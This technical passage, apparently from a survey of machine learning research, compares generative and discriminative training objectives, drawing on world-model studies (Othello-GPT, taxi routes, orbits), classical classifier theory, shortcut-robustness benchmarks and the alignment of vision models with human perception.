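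Across 47 open models, the ratio correlated at 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, while information about the following tokens correlated at only 0.08 on its own. A representation's efficiency seems to matter more than the amount of predictive information in it, although correlations across finished models cannot establish the cause.

A classifier of odd and even digits can discard everything except one bit, as in neural collapse, but a next-token predictor has to keep whatever helps predict the rest of the text. Most of the information Conklin and colleagues found was about local context, but they could measure context only up to four tokens at a time, so they would have missed a running total or the position in a board game. It is therefore hard to tell from their measurements how much of what the predictor keeps is deep structure.

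### Othello-GPT

Board games allow a more direct test, because researchers know exactly what produced the data. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves does not include the discs' colours, but they determine which moves are legal next.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each game written as a list of squares. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible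 games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes, which are small separate networks, to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from Othello-GPT's internal numbers. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong on about 26%. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the internal numbers until the probe read one square differently, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors, scored against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards never appeared in Othello-GPT's training data, so its predictions must depend on something that works like a board rather than on a list of familiar positions.

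Linear probes, which are simpler, had failed in this first study, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work on the same network if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven models learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labelled boards, and they learned very similar features.

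### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that legal predictions and accurate probes are not enough to show that a model has recovered the rules of its domain. They prove that a model has recovered those rules if its next-token predictions are exactly right in every situation, but a model whose predictions are nearly right can still be very far from recovering them. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 picks a legal move in more than 99% of situations, yet it represents nothing about the board.

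Their main test used Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them as lists of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying traffic, and one from random walks through the streets. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

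The researchers then tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, as leading to the same place, by checking whether they allowed the same onward directions after both. A second test checked whether each network could tell different situations apart by the directions possible in only one of them. Finally, the researchers forced detours by replacing 10% of the turns with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

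| | Shortest routes | Varying traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Recognises the same situation | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Tells different situations apart | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes despite detours | 6% | 4% | 100% |

Even the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes stayed much closer to the real one. Random errors in using an accurate map therefore don't fully explain the network's mistakes.

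The variety of routes seems to have mattered more than the amount of training. The varying-traffic network had about 17 times as many weights as the shortest-route network and 14 times as many training tokens, yet did no better on the new tests. The random-walk network was the same size as the varying-traffic network and trained on less than three times as many tokens, but did far better. Predicting only efficient routes rarely requires a network to represent what happens after a wrong turn.

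The same tests on Othello support this. The original Othello-GPT recognised identical boards 98% of the time, and 97% of its games stayed legal when random legal moves replaced 10% of its own. Li and colleagues had also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games. That version almost never recognised identical boards, and only 5% of its games stayed legal under the same replacement. The championship games were both fewer and less varied, so Othello alone cannot show which difference mattered. But the results for Othello-GPT and the taxi networks no longer conflict, because imitation produced a coherent model where the training data repeatedly covered all parts of the domain and a patchy one otherwise.

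### Planetary orbits

A network may represent its domain well enough for prediction but fail to use that representation for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

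They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for formulas that fit its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different and nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of them cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

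Missing information about mass does not seem to explain the transformer's failure. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the training data contain almost no information about it. But Vafa and colleagues supplied two known force values for every test system, and repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The result was again a nonsensical formula.

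They also returned to Othello. On small new tasks that depended only on the board, a transformer pre-trained on 20 million games was no more consistent across move orders that led to the same board than one without pre-training (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). When they trained a network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. This fits the training objective, which rewards a model for distinguishing boards only if the difference affects a later move. It also qualifies the earlier result, because a network may not use the representation that controls its predictions when it learns something new.

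Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the data was encoded. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained networks on plain coordinates in a simpler version of the task, and added noise to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors.

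The networks then represented different quantities depending on how many earlier positions they could use. When they could use 100, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they could use only two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The ellipse corresponds to Kepler's description of the planets' paths, and the force to Newton's explanation of them.

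Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not repeat the test of learning a new task, so their networks might still fail it. They also chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. Still, their result changes what the original failure means, because an ellipse completely describes a planet's path around a fixed sun. A network that fits one has found real structure in the data, though not the structure the researchers were looking for. The networks with longer windows also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise, so in this task the imitation objective itself favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces.

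## The same classification task learned both ways

An image classifier and a language model differ in data, task and usually network size, as well as in objective. A cleaner comparison trains two models on the same labelled examples. One learns p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input, and the other, called a generative classifier, learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given the label. Statisticians compared these approaches decades before deep learning, and their results still shape what researchers expect.

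### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Suppose a program has to sort comments into toxic and acceptable ones according to which of n words they contain. Naive Bayes, the simplest generative classifier, counts how often each word occurs in comments of each class, and treats the words as independent of one another within a class. Its score for a comment is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{toxic})}{p(\text{acceptable})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i|\text{toxic})}{p(x_i|\text{acceptable})}$$

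where x_i records whether word i is present. A positive score means "toxic". Logistic regression is the discriminative counterpart. It also adds up one weight per word, but it chooses all the weights together so that the total predicts the labels as well as possible.

With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best available weights, so naive Bayes can at most match it. Suppose "shut" and "up" always occur together, and the pair is three times as common in toxic comments as in acceptable ones. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by nine instead of three. If the comment also contains "thanks", which is five times as common in acceptable comments, the true odds are 3 to 5 and the comment is probably acceptable. Naive Bayes calculates odds of 9 to 5 and labels it toxic. More data will not correct this error. Logistic regression can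 avoid it by giving "shut" and "up" half the weight that naive Bayes gives them.

With little data, naive Bayes often does better, and Ng and Jordan showed why in 2001. Naive Bayes needs only two frequencies per word, one for each class, and estimates each separately. With m comments in each class, the chance that a given frequency is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). For n words, the chance that any of the 2n frequencies is off by that much is at most 4n·e^(−2ε²m). The number of comments needed to keep this chance below 5% grows with the logarithm of n. With ε = 0.1, it is about 450 per class for 100 words and about 680 for 10,000 words.

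Logistic regression with n weights can need a number of training examples proportional to n. A linear classifier with n weights can generally fit any labelling of n examples, even a random one. A perfect score on the training set is therefore little evidence that the weights are right until there are more examples than weights.

Small errors in 10,000 weights could still add up to a large error in naive Bayes's score. The logarithmic result therefore requires, roughly, that a fixed share of the features carry information about the label, so that the score grows with n too. Ng and Jordan also compared the methods on 15 small datasets. Naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number grew, except in a few cases where the dataset was probably too small. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative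 Classifiers"*, doubted that these two regimes are reliable, since the outcome depends on whether the generative model's assumptions fit the data.

Efron had found a much smaller advantage for the generative model in 1975. He compared logistic regression with normal discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points. Even when the data had that shape, logistic regression was only a third to a half less efficient, needing about 1.5 to 2 times as many examples. Ng and Jordan attribute much of the difference between his result and theirs to the independence assumption. Efron's model allowed the features to be correlated, so with 100 features it had to estimate 5,050 variances and covariances, while naive Bayes estimates 100 variances. The fast start therefore comes from a strong assumption about the inputs, and a model of the inputs without such an assumption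 may not start as fast.

*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to the small linear classifiers that researchers train on the frozen features of large networks. But a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, does not treat words as independent, so the classical results do not establish how a generative transformer would compare with a discriminative one.

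### How a language model and a diffusion model classify

To build a generative classifier from a next-token predictor, also called an autoregressive model, researchers put a special token for the label at the start of each training text. The training is otherwise unchanged. To classify a new comment, it processes the comment once with each possible label in front. Suppose it gives the words of "thanks for nothing" these probabilities:

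| Word | With "toxic" in front | With "acceptable" in front |
|---|---|---|
| thanks | 1/100 | 1/20 |
| for | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| nothing | 1/10 | 1/200 |
| Whole comment | 1/4,000 | 1/16,000 |

The comment is four times as probable under "toxic". If the two classes are equally common, the probability that it is toxic is 80%. If only one comment in ten is toxic, the odds fall to 4 to 9 and the probability to 31%. The word "for" has no effect on the decision, although the model had to learn to predict it like any other word.

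A diffusion model can classify images in a similar way, without any further training. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, call their procedure Diffusion Classifier:

1. Draw a random noise level and some random noise, and mix the noise into the image.
2. Run the network once for each class, with the class name or number as the condition, and record how well it predicts the noise.
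3. Repeat with other noise levels and other noise, then pick the class with the lowest average error.

The average squared error for a class, E_y, stands in for −log p(x|y). If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y|x)\approx\frac{e^{-E_y}}{\sum_{k}e^{-E_k}}$$

Using the same noise for every class is important. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, the error varied widely from one draw of noise to the next, but the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier. If one draw gives errors of 100 and 101, and another gives 140 and 141, the first class's error is lower by 1 both times. If each class had separate draws, random variation would hide that difference.

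An ordinary classifier runs its network once per image. Diffusion Classifier needs hundreds of runs for each plausible class, so it takes longer when there are more classes. Li and colleagues reduced the number of runs by eliminating classes in stages. On a set of photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, they tried each breed 25 times, kept the best five, and tried those another 225 times. This reduced the runs per photograph from 9,250 to 2,050, which take 18 seconds on one graphics card. An ImageNet photograph, with 1,000 possible classes, still took about 1,000 seconds. At that speed, one card would take about 19 months to classify the 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test.

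Later work has reduced the computation needed without removing the problem. *BiGain* (2026) still uses elimination in stages. *Noise Matters* (2025) describes a way to learn good noise from a few labelled images instead of drawing it at random. On ImageNet, with 16 images per class, using the learned noise was about 3 percentage points more accurate than averaging over five random draws and took about a quarter of the total time.

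Text takes much less compute, at one run per label. A single run is enough if the label comes at the end of the text. The model then predicts the text first and the label last, which amounts to learning p(x) and p(y|x) instead of p(x|y).

### Transformers on nine text datasets

In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two regimes of Ng and Jordan also appear in transformers, using 2,835 training runs on nine datasets of news, reviews and tweets. They trained every model from scratch, with 1, 6 or 12 layers, on between 128 examples and the full dataset. The discriminative model was an encoder, which reads the text in both directions and outputs a label. The others learned to predict text as well: an autoregressive model with the label first, another with the label last, a masked model like BERT, and a diffusion model that restores masked words.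 The main measure was the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

The results depended on model size. With one layer, every model performed close to chance on small samples, and only the encoder improved much with more data. With six layers, the diffusion model was best on small samples and the encoder overtook it on larger ones, as the classical result would suggest. With 12 layers, the diffusion model and the label-first model both beat the encoder on small samples, and their lead shrank with more data.

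But at 12 layers with full data, the masked model won on all nine datasets. Kasa and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in the text acts as a form of pre-training and steers the network towards solutions that generalise better. The masked model also trained for 200 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the encoder, which may explain part of its lead.

The encoder did better on calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the comments it gives an 80% probability of being toxic really are toxic. On movie reviews with five grades from very negative to very positive, the encoder was well calibrated at every sample size, while the masked model needed a lot of data. The diffusion model's set-up did not produce usable probabilities. Among the 12-layer autoregressive models trained on small samples, the label-first version was better calibrated than the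 label-last one on seven of the nine datasets.

The researchers also damaged the test texts by deleting random words or replacing them with other random words. The table shows how much damage the 12-layer models could take, on average, before their score fell by 10%.

| | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51% | 32% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 38% | 29% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 47% | 22% |
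| Masked | 34% | 31% |
| Diffusion | 54% | 36% |

The diffusion model tolerated the most damage, probably because it was trained on heavily masked text. The label-first model, the most direct descendant of naive Bayes here, did worse than the encoder on both tests. A generative objective therefore does not make a classifier robust to every kind of change in its input. The experiments also did not test what happens when a shortcut stops working, which is a different problem from random noise.

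### Effective robustness

To compare classifiers under distribution shift, researchers have to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary test data to 75% on shifted data, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses far more. Their measure, effective robustness, is

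$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here β is the shifted accuracy that standard models typically reach for a given ordinary accuracy. If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted data, and those with 90% reach 80%, the first model has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. Accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of it. Most techniques designed to make classifiers robust did not raise accuracy on the new set beyond what this relationship predicted. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural distribution shifts, typically by one or two percentage points among the more accurate models. Even this did not always help, and one network trained on 300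 million images gained nothing.

Li and colleagues then applied Diffusion Classifier to a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. The table compares this classifier with two discriminative networks trained on the same dataset. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
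|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 69.6% | 20.8% | 39.9% |
| Diffusion Classifier | 79.1% | 66.7% | 30.2% | 33.9% |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion model was 15 to 25 points above the line for discriminative models, without any extra training data, but it had no such advantage on the other two shifted sets. The researchers point out that ImageNet-A may favour a new kind of model simply because a discriminative network selected the hard pictures, and a generative classifier makes different mistakes. The result also depended on image size, as a version using 256-pixel images instead of 512-pixel ones reached only 20.0% on ImageNet-A. The result was a reason to test generative classifiers on data with known shortcuts, but it was weak evidence of general robustness.

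### Five benchmarks with shortcuts

That test came from Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, whose first author had also led the work on Diffusion Classifier. They used five standard benchmarks:

- Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background.
- CelebA, portraits to sort into blond and not blond, with very few blond men.
- Camelyon, microscope slides of tissue from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing.
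- FMoW, satellite images to sort by land use, tested on later years and on the region where the model does worst.
- CivilComments, online comments to sort into toxic and acceptable, where mentions of certain groups of people go with the label "toxic".

The generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and a label-first autoregressive model for text. The discriminative ones were ResNets for images and an encoder for text. Besides standard training, the researchers tried three methods for countering shortcuts, such as giving more weight to examples that a first network got wrong. They trained every classifier from scratch and chose settings by ordinary accuracy, without any information about the shortcut. "Shifted accuracy" in the table is worst-group accuracy for every benchmark except Camelyon, where it is accuracy at the fourth hospital.

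| | Ordinary accuracy, standard | Ordinary accuracy, generative | Shifted accuracy, standard | Shifted accuracy, best discriminative | Shifted accuracy, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
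| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest shifted accuracy on all five benchmarks, though on CelebA its lead over a discriminative network trained on equal numbers from each class was only half a point. On CivilComments, the worst group's error rate fell from about 47% to 39%, but the overall error rate more than doubled, from 9% to 20%, so a website that moderates millions of comments might well prefer the standard classifier.

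Li and colleagues plotted ordinary against shifted accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers were on the same line as the discriminative ones but further along it, which means they were better at the task as a whole. The Waterbirds figure, though the most impressive, is therefore not a case of effective robustness. The generative classifiers did show effective robustness, with results above the line, on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon.

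Discriminative training can also produce such gains. With the penalty on large scores that Puli and colleagues tested, a discriminative classifier did about as well as the generative one on the worst group in Waterbirds, and better on the worst group in the comments. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Puli and colleagues' standard classifiers already did much better than those of Li and colleagues. This difference suggests that the 32.2% figure for standard training depends a good deal on the set-up.

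### Checks on size and pre-training

The diffusion models had 395 million weights and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, so size might explain the difference. Li and colleagues therefore trained larger ResNets with many settings. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 did not help on Waterbirds or Camelyon. On FMoW, ResNet-101 improved on ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 brought no further gain. However, even a ResNet-152 has only about 60 million weights, far fewer than the diffusion models. The evidence from text is better because the generative model was the smaller one, with 42 million weights compared with 67 million for the discriminative encoder.

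Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments, on both ordinary and shifted data. On Camelyon, a small one did clearly better on data from the fourth hospital than one 5.5 times as large, which suggests that generative classifiers can overfit too.

The diffusion models also worked on compressed images from an encoder trained on other pictures. When the researchers replaced this encoder with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy at Camelyon's fourth hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. Part of the gain on Waterbirds therefore came from the encoder's earlier training, but 61.7% is still almost twice the best discriminative result.

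They gave the discriminative classifier a similar advantage on CelebA by using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labels. Pretraining helped, but at a given ordinary accuracy the ResNet-50 was still less robust than a generative classifier trained only on CelebA.

### The error signal

Li and colleagues expected the error signal to fade once a discriminative model had learned a shortcut, but not in a generative model, which has to predict the whole comment. They tested this on CivilComments by measuring the size of the gradient, which determines how much each example changes the weights. In the discriminative model, the gradient soon almost vanished on comments where the shortcut worked. On toxic comments that mentioned Black people, the minority group in this test, the gradient started high but also shrank. In the generative model, it was about the same for both groups and rose slightly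 during training.

This confirms that the generative model had more left to learn, but the size of a gradient does not show what the model is learning. Much of the signal from a comment is about spelling, grammar and topic, which may be unrelated to whether the comment is toxic.

The researchers repeatedly generated a portrait from the same starting noise as the CelebA model trained, and blond men became more probable. The model was learning to separate hair colour from gender. It reached 90% accuracy while its portraits still had obvious flaws, because it only had to score the right label as more compatible with the image than the wrong one. Its loss on new images indicated its accuracy better than the quality of its portraits did, since accuracy rose as the loss fell.

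### Where the label goes

If predicting the whole input teaches a model better features, adding that prediction task to an ordinary classifier should make it more robust. Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments with a single autoregressive design. They kept the number of weights the same and changed only where the label appeared and which tokens counted towards the loss.

| Training objective | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
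|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x): predict the label after the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x): predict the comment, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y): predict the comment after the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the comments did not change worst-group accuracy when the label came last. Moving the label to the front raised it by 26 points. This is surprising because the model learns the same joint probability of comment x and label y in either order, since p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y).

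If the classes are equally frequent, or if p(y) is counted from the data, perfect models of both kinds would give the same answers, so the difference must come from how imperfect models learn.

A likely explanation is that the label-last model still makes its decision in a single step at the end. Predicting the text may well give it richer features, but that last step doesn't have to use them and can still rely on a shortcut. The label-first model decides by comparing how well each label accounts for every word, without a separate decision step, so a mention of a particular group is only one piece of evidence among many. This comparison may also explain its low ordinary accuracy, since small errors in predicting many irrelevant words can outweigh the few words that matter.

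The experiment counts against the claim that imitation alone gives a model robust features, or at least features that a classifier will use robustly. The label-last model learned to imitate the same comments, but this did not make it more robust. However, the model was small and learned only from the comments in the benchmark, so the result does not show what happens when a network first learns to predict a large and varied body of text.

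Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) object in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that much of the evidence for shortcut avoidance does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture, and that most of it does not come from text. The first objection applies to the main comparison on CivilComments, where the standard classifier was an encoder that read each comment in both directions and the generative classifier read only from left to right. The experiment with the label's position avoids this problem because it used one architecture throughout. Architecture clearly matters too, because the left-to-right discriminative model reached only 35.7% on the worst group, while the encoder reached 53.3%. The gain from learning p(x|y) is therefore 26 points over the left-to-right discriminative model and 8 points over the encoder.

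### A Gaussian example

To see when each approach wins, Li and colleagues studied a problem simple enough to work out by hand. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature is y plus random noise with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.15 it almost never has the wrong sign.
- The shortcut is y times B in 90% of examples, and −y times B in the other 10%. A large B makes it more conspicuous.
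- About a thousand further features are pure noise, with variance σ²_noise.

The discriminative method is logistic regression. The generative one is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a form of the normal discriminant analysis that Efron studied. It fits a Gaussian cloud to each class, with the same spread Σ for both, and its weights are

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. A feature gets a large weight if its means are far apart compared with how much it varies within a class.

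With unlimited data, each feature's weight is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. The core feature's means are 2 apart and its variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, so its weight is 2/0.0225 = 88.9. The shortcut averages 0.8B in one class and −0.8B in the other, so its means are 1.6B apart. Its variance is 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/(0.36B²) = 4.44/B. The shortcut's value is always B or −B, so it adds or subtracts 4.44 whatever B is, while a typical core feature value adds or subtracts 88.9. The core feature therefore still decides almost every case in which the shortcut is wrong.

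Making the shortcut more conspicuous does not increase its influence in LDA. Logistic regression behaves differently because it favors large margins. In the experiments with σ²_noise = 0.36, logistic regression gave the shortcut considerable weight until it had thousands of training examples, while LDA gave it almost none after 16 examples. Their ordinary accuracy was about the same, so the generative method's advantage here was in which features it used, not in the faster learning that Ng and Jordan described.

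The advantage depends on a reliable core feature. If σ rises from 0.15 to 0.6, the core feature alone would still be right about 95% of the time, but its weight in LDA falls to 2/0.36 = 5.56, close to the shortcut's 4.44. When the shortcut is wrong, the core feature outweighs it only if it exceeds 0.8 in the right direction, which happens in 63% of cases. Overall accuracy is about 96%, so LDA gains one point of ordinary accuracy over the core feature alone but loses most of its robustness. In the experiments at this setting, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

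Li and colleagues then varied B and the noise, using 32 training examples, and mapped which method did better. They found three main regions:

| Noise features | Better on ordinary data | Better on shifted data | Benchmarks with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Generative | Generative | Waterbirds, FMoW |
| Moderate, with a strong shortcut | Discriminative | Generative | CelebA, CivilComments |
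| Weak | Discriminative | Discriminative | None |

Camelyon is on the border between the first two. When the noise features are strong, logistic regression can memorise its training examples by using the features' large random values to widen the margin. When they are moderate, it memorises less, and a strong shortcut keeps its ordinary accuracy high but causes errors on the exceptions. When they are weak, they are little use for memorising, so logistic regression is less able to overfit. LDA must still estimate more than 500,000 variances and covariances from 32 examples, which probably explains why it does worse there.

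The researchers placed the five benchmarks in these regions based on which classifier had performed better, without measuring noise or shortcuts in the photographs and comments. The map therefore explains the results after the fact but cannot yet predict them for a new dataset. Prediction would require knowing which feature is the core one and how consistently it goes with the label.

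## How representations change when only the objective changes

To isolate the effect of an objective, researchers would have to train the same network design twice on the same data and change only the objective, and few studies come close to this. In most comparisons, the generative and discriminative models also differ in architecture, size and training data, and the effects of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of the objective. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from vision research, where researchers usually ask which kind of model is closer to human vision.

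### A blur that imitates a generative model

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported in 2023 that Google's diffusion model Imagen classified images in a more human-like way than any earlier model. In the cue-conflict test it almost always chose an object's shape over its texture. It also had the highest error consistency, which measures whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures. Suppose a model and a person are each right on 80% of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 68% by chance (64% both right, 4% both wrong). If they agree on 80%, the error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

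Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine texture. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested an open version of CLIP on pictures they had shrunk in the same way and then enlarged, without changing the network's weights. They also tried an ordinary blur.

| | Shape choices | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered pictures |
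|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| CLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| CLIP, pictures blurred | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

Shrinking the pictures is a fairer test than blurring them, because Wolff and colleagues chose the strength of the blur by its results on this benchmark. Shrinking still closed most of the gap in shape choices and put CLIP ahead of Imagen in error consistency. CLIP must already have had features for recognising shape, but texture outweighed them in sharp pictures. A diffusion model that worked on sharper pictures might also prefer shape, so the generative objective may still contribute something, but Imagen's scores are no longer good evidence that it does.

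Chang Ortega and colleagues give two further examples. Linhardt and colleagues found in 2024 that diffusion models were no better than standard ImageNet classifiers at matching people's choices of the odd one out in a set of pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2023 that the objective and the dataset affected agreement with human similarity judgements more than the architecture did. The objective therefore seems to matter in some comparisons.

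### The energy function

Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the objective within a single design, the joint energy-based model of Grathwohl and colleagues, which classifies images and also estimates log p(x) from the same class scores. The estimate uses a quantity called energy. For an image x and a label y, the energy is the class score f_y(x) with the sign reversed, so a low energy means a good match. The energy of the image alone combines the scores for all classes:

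$$E(x)=-\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

The model assigns an image x a probability proportional to e^(−E(x)), where E(x) is the image's energy. Suppose one photograph gets scores of 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and another gets 10 and 7. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 95% both times, but the energies are −5.05 and −10.05. The model assigns the second photograph a probability e⁵, or about 148, times that of the first.

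Turning these proportions into probabilities would require summing over every possible image, which is infeasible. Training instead lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. The program generates each image by taking a stored earlier sample and changing it 20 times, each time moving it slightly towards lower energy and adding a little noise. When the generated images resemble the real ones, the two adjustments balance.

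A mixing coefficient α sets the weight of each objective. With L_D as the average of log p(y|x) and L_G as the average of log p(x), training maximises

$$L=\alpha\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L_D\rVert}{\lVert\nabla L_G\rVert}\,L_G+(1-\alpha)\,L_D$$

The fraction puts the two gradients on the same scale, because one can otherwise be orders of magnitude larger than the other. At α = 0 the network is a plain classifier, and at α = 1 it learns only to model the images. The researchers trained 11 networks on each of three datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of computer-rendered surfaces), with α ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

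### Six comparisons with people

They then compared the networks with people in six ways.

| Comparison | What people did | α closest to people |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Chose which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original | 0.6 |
| Gloss | Rated 50 rendered surfaces from matte to glossy | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Labelled small photographs, about 51 people for each | 0.8 |
| Errors | Classified distorted pictures | 0.5–0.6 |
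| Shape or texture | Classified cue-conflict pictures | 0.5–0.6 |
| Important regions | Clicked on the parts of a picture that identified the object | 0.3 |

The closest match was always a network trained on a mixture of objectives. In the similarity comparison, the network at α = 0.6 scored highest on the task in the table. On a second task, detecting barely visible differences, it scored 57.5%, while the best ordinary classifier scored 58.4%.

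The gloss result reverses the conclusion of a 2021 study by Storrs, Anderson and Fleming, in which a generative network predicted people's gloss ratings better than a classifier did. The networks in that study had different architectures. When the architecture was the same, the purely discriminative network predicted the ratings better than the purely generative one, and the mixture at α = 0.5 did better than both of the 2021 models.

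Shape choices rose steadily with α, to nearly 70% in the best mixtures. The best match in the table is still near the middle, apparently because Chang Ortega and colleagues also took accuracy into account. The researchers suggest that local texture is often enough to name an object, while a model of whole images has to give a low probability to pictures whose parts do not fit together. In a further test that supports this, they moved a cue-conflict picture towards lower energy before classifying it. The networks with α of 0.3 or more then chose shape more often, while the plain classifier hardly changed.

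The results at α = 1 are harder to interpret because that network never saw a label. Its class scores are essentially random, so the researchers discount its shape score. The comparisons of errors and uncertainty presumably have the same problem, since they also need class predictions, but the similarity and gloss comparisons avoid it by using the network's internal representations. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a classifier becomes more human-like with some generative training than that a generative model needs labels. The networks were also fairly small, and each setting had only two or three runs. Even the best network scored below Imagen and Stable Diffusion, another diffusion model, on error consistency.

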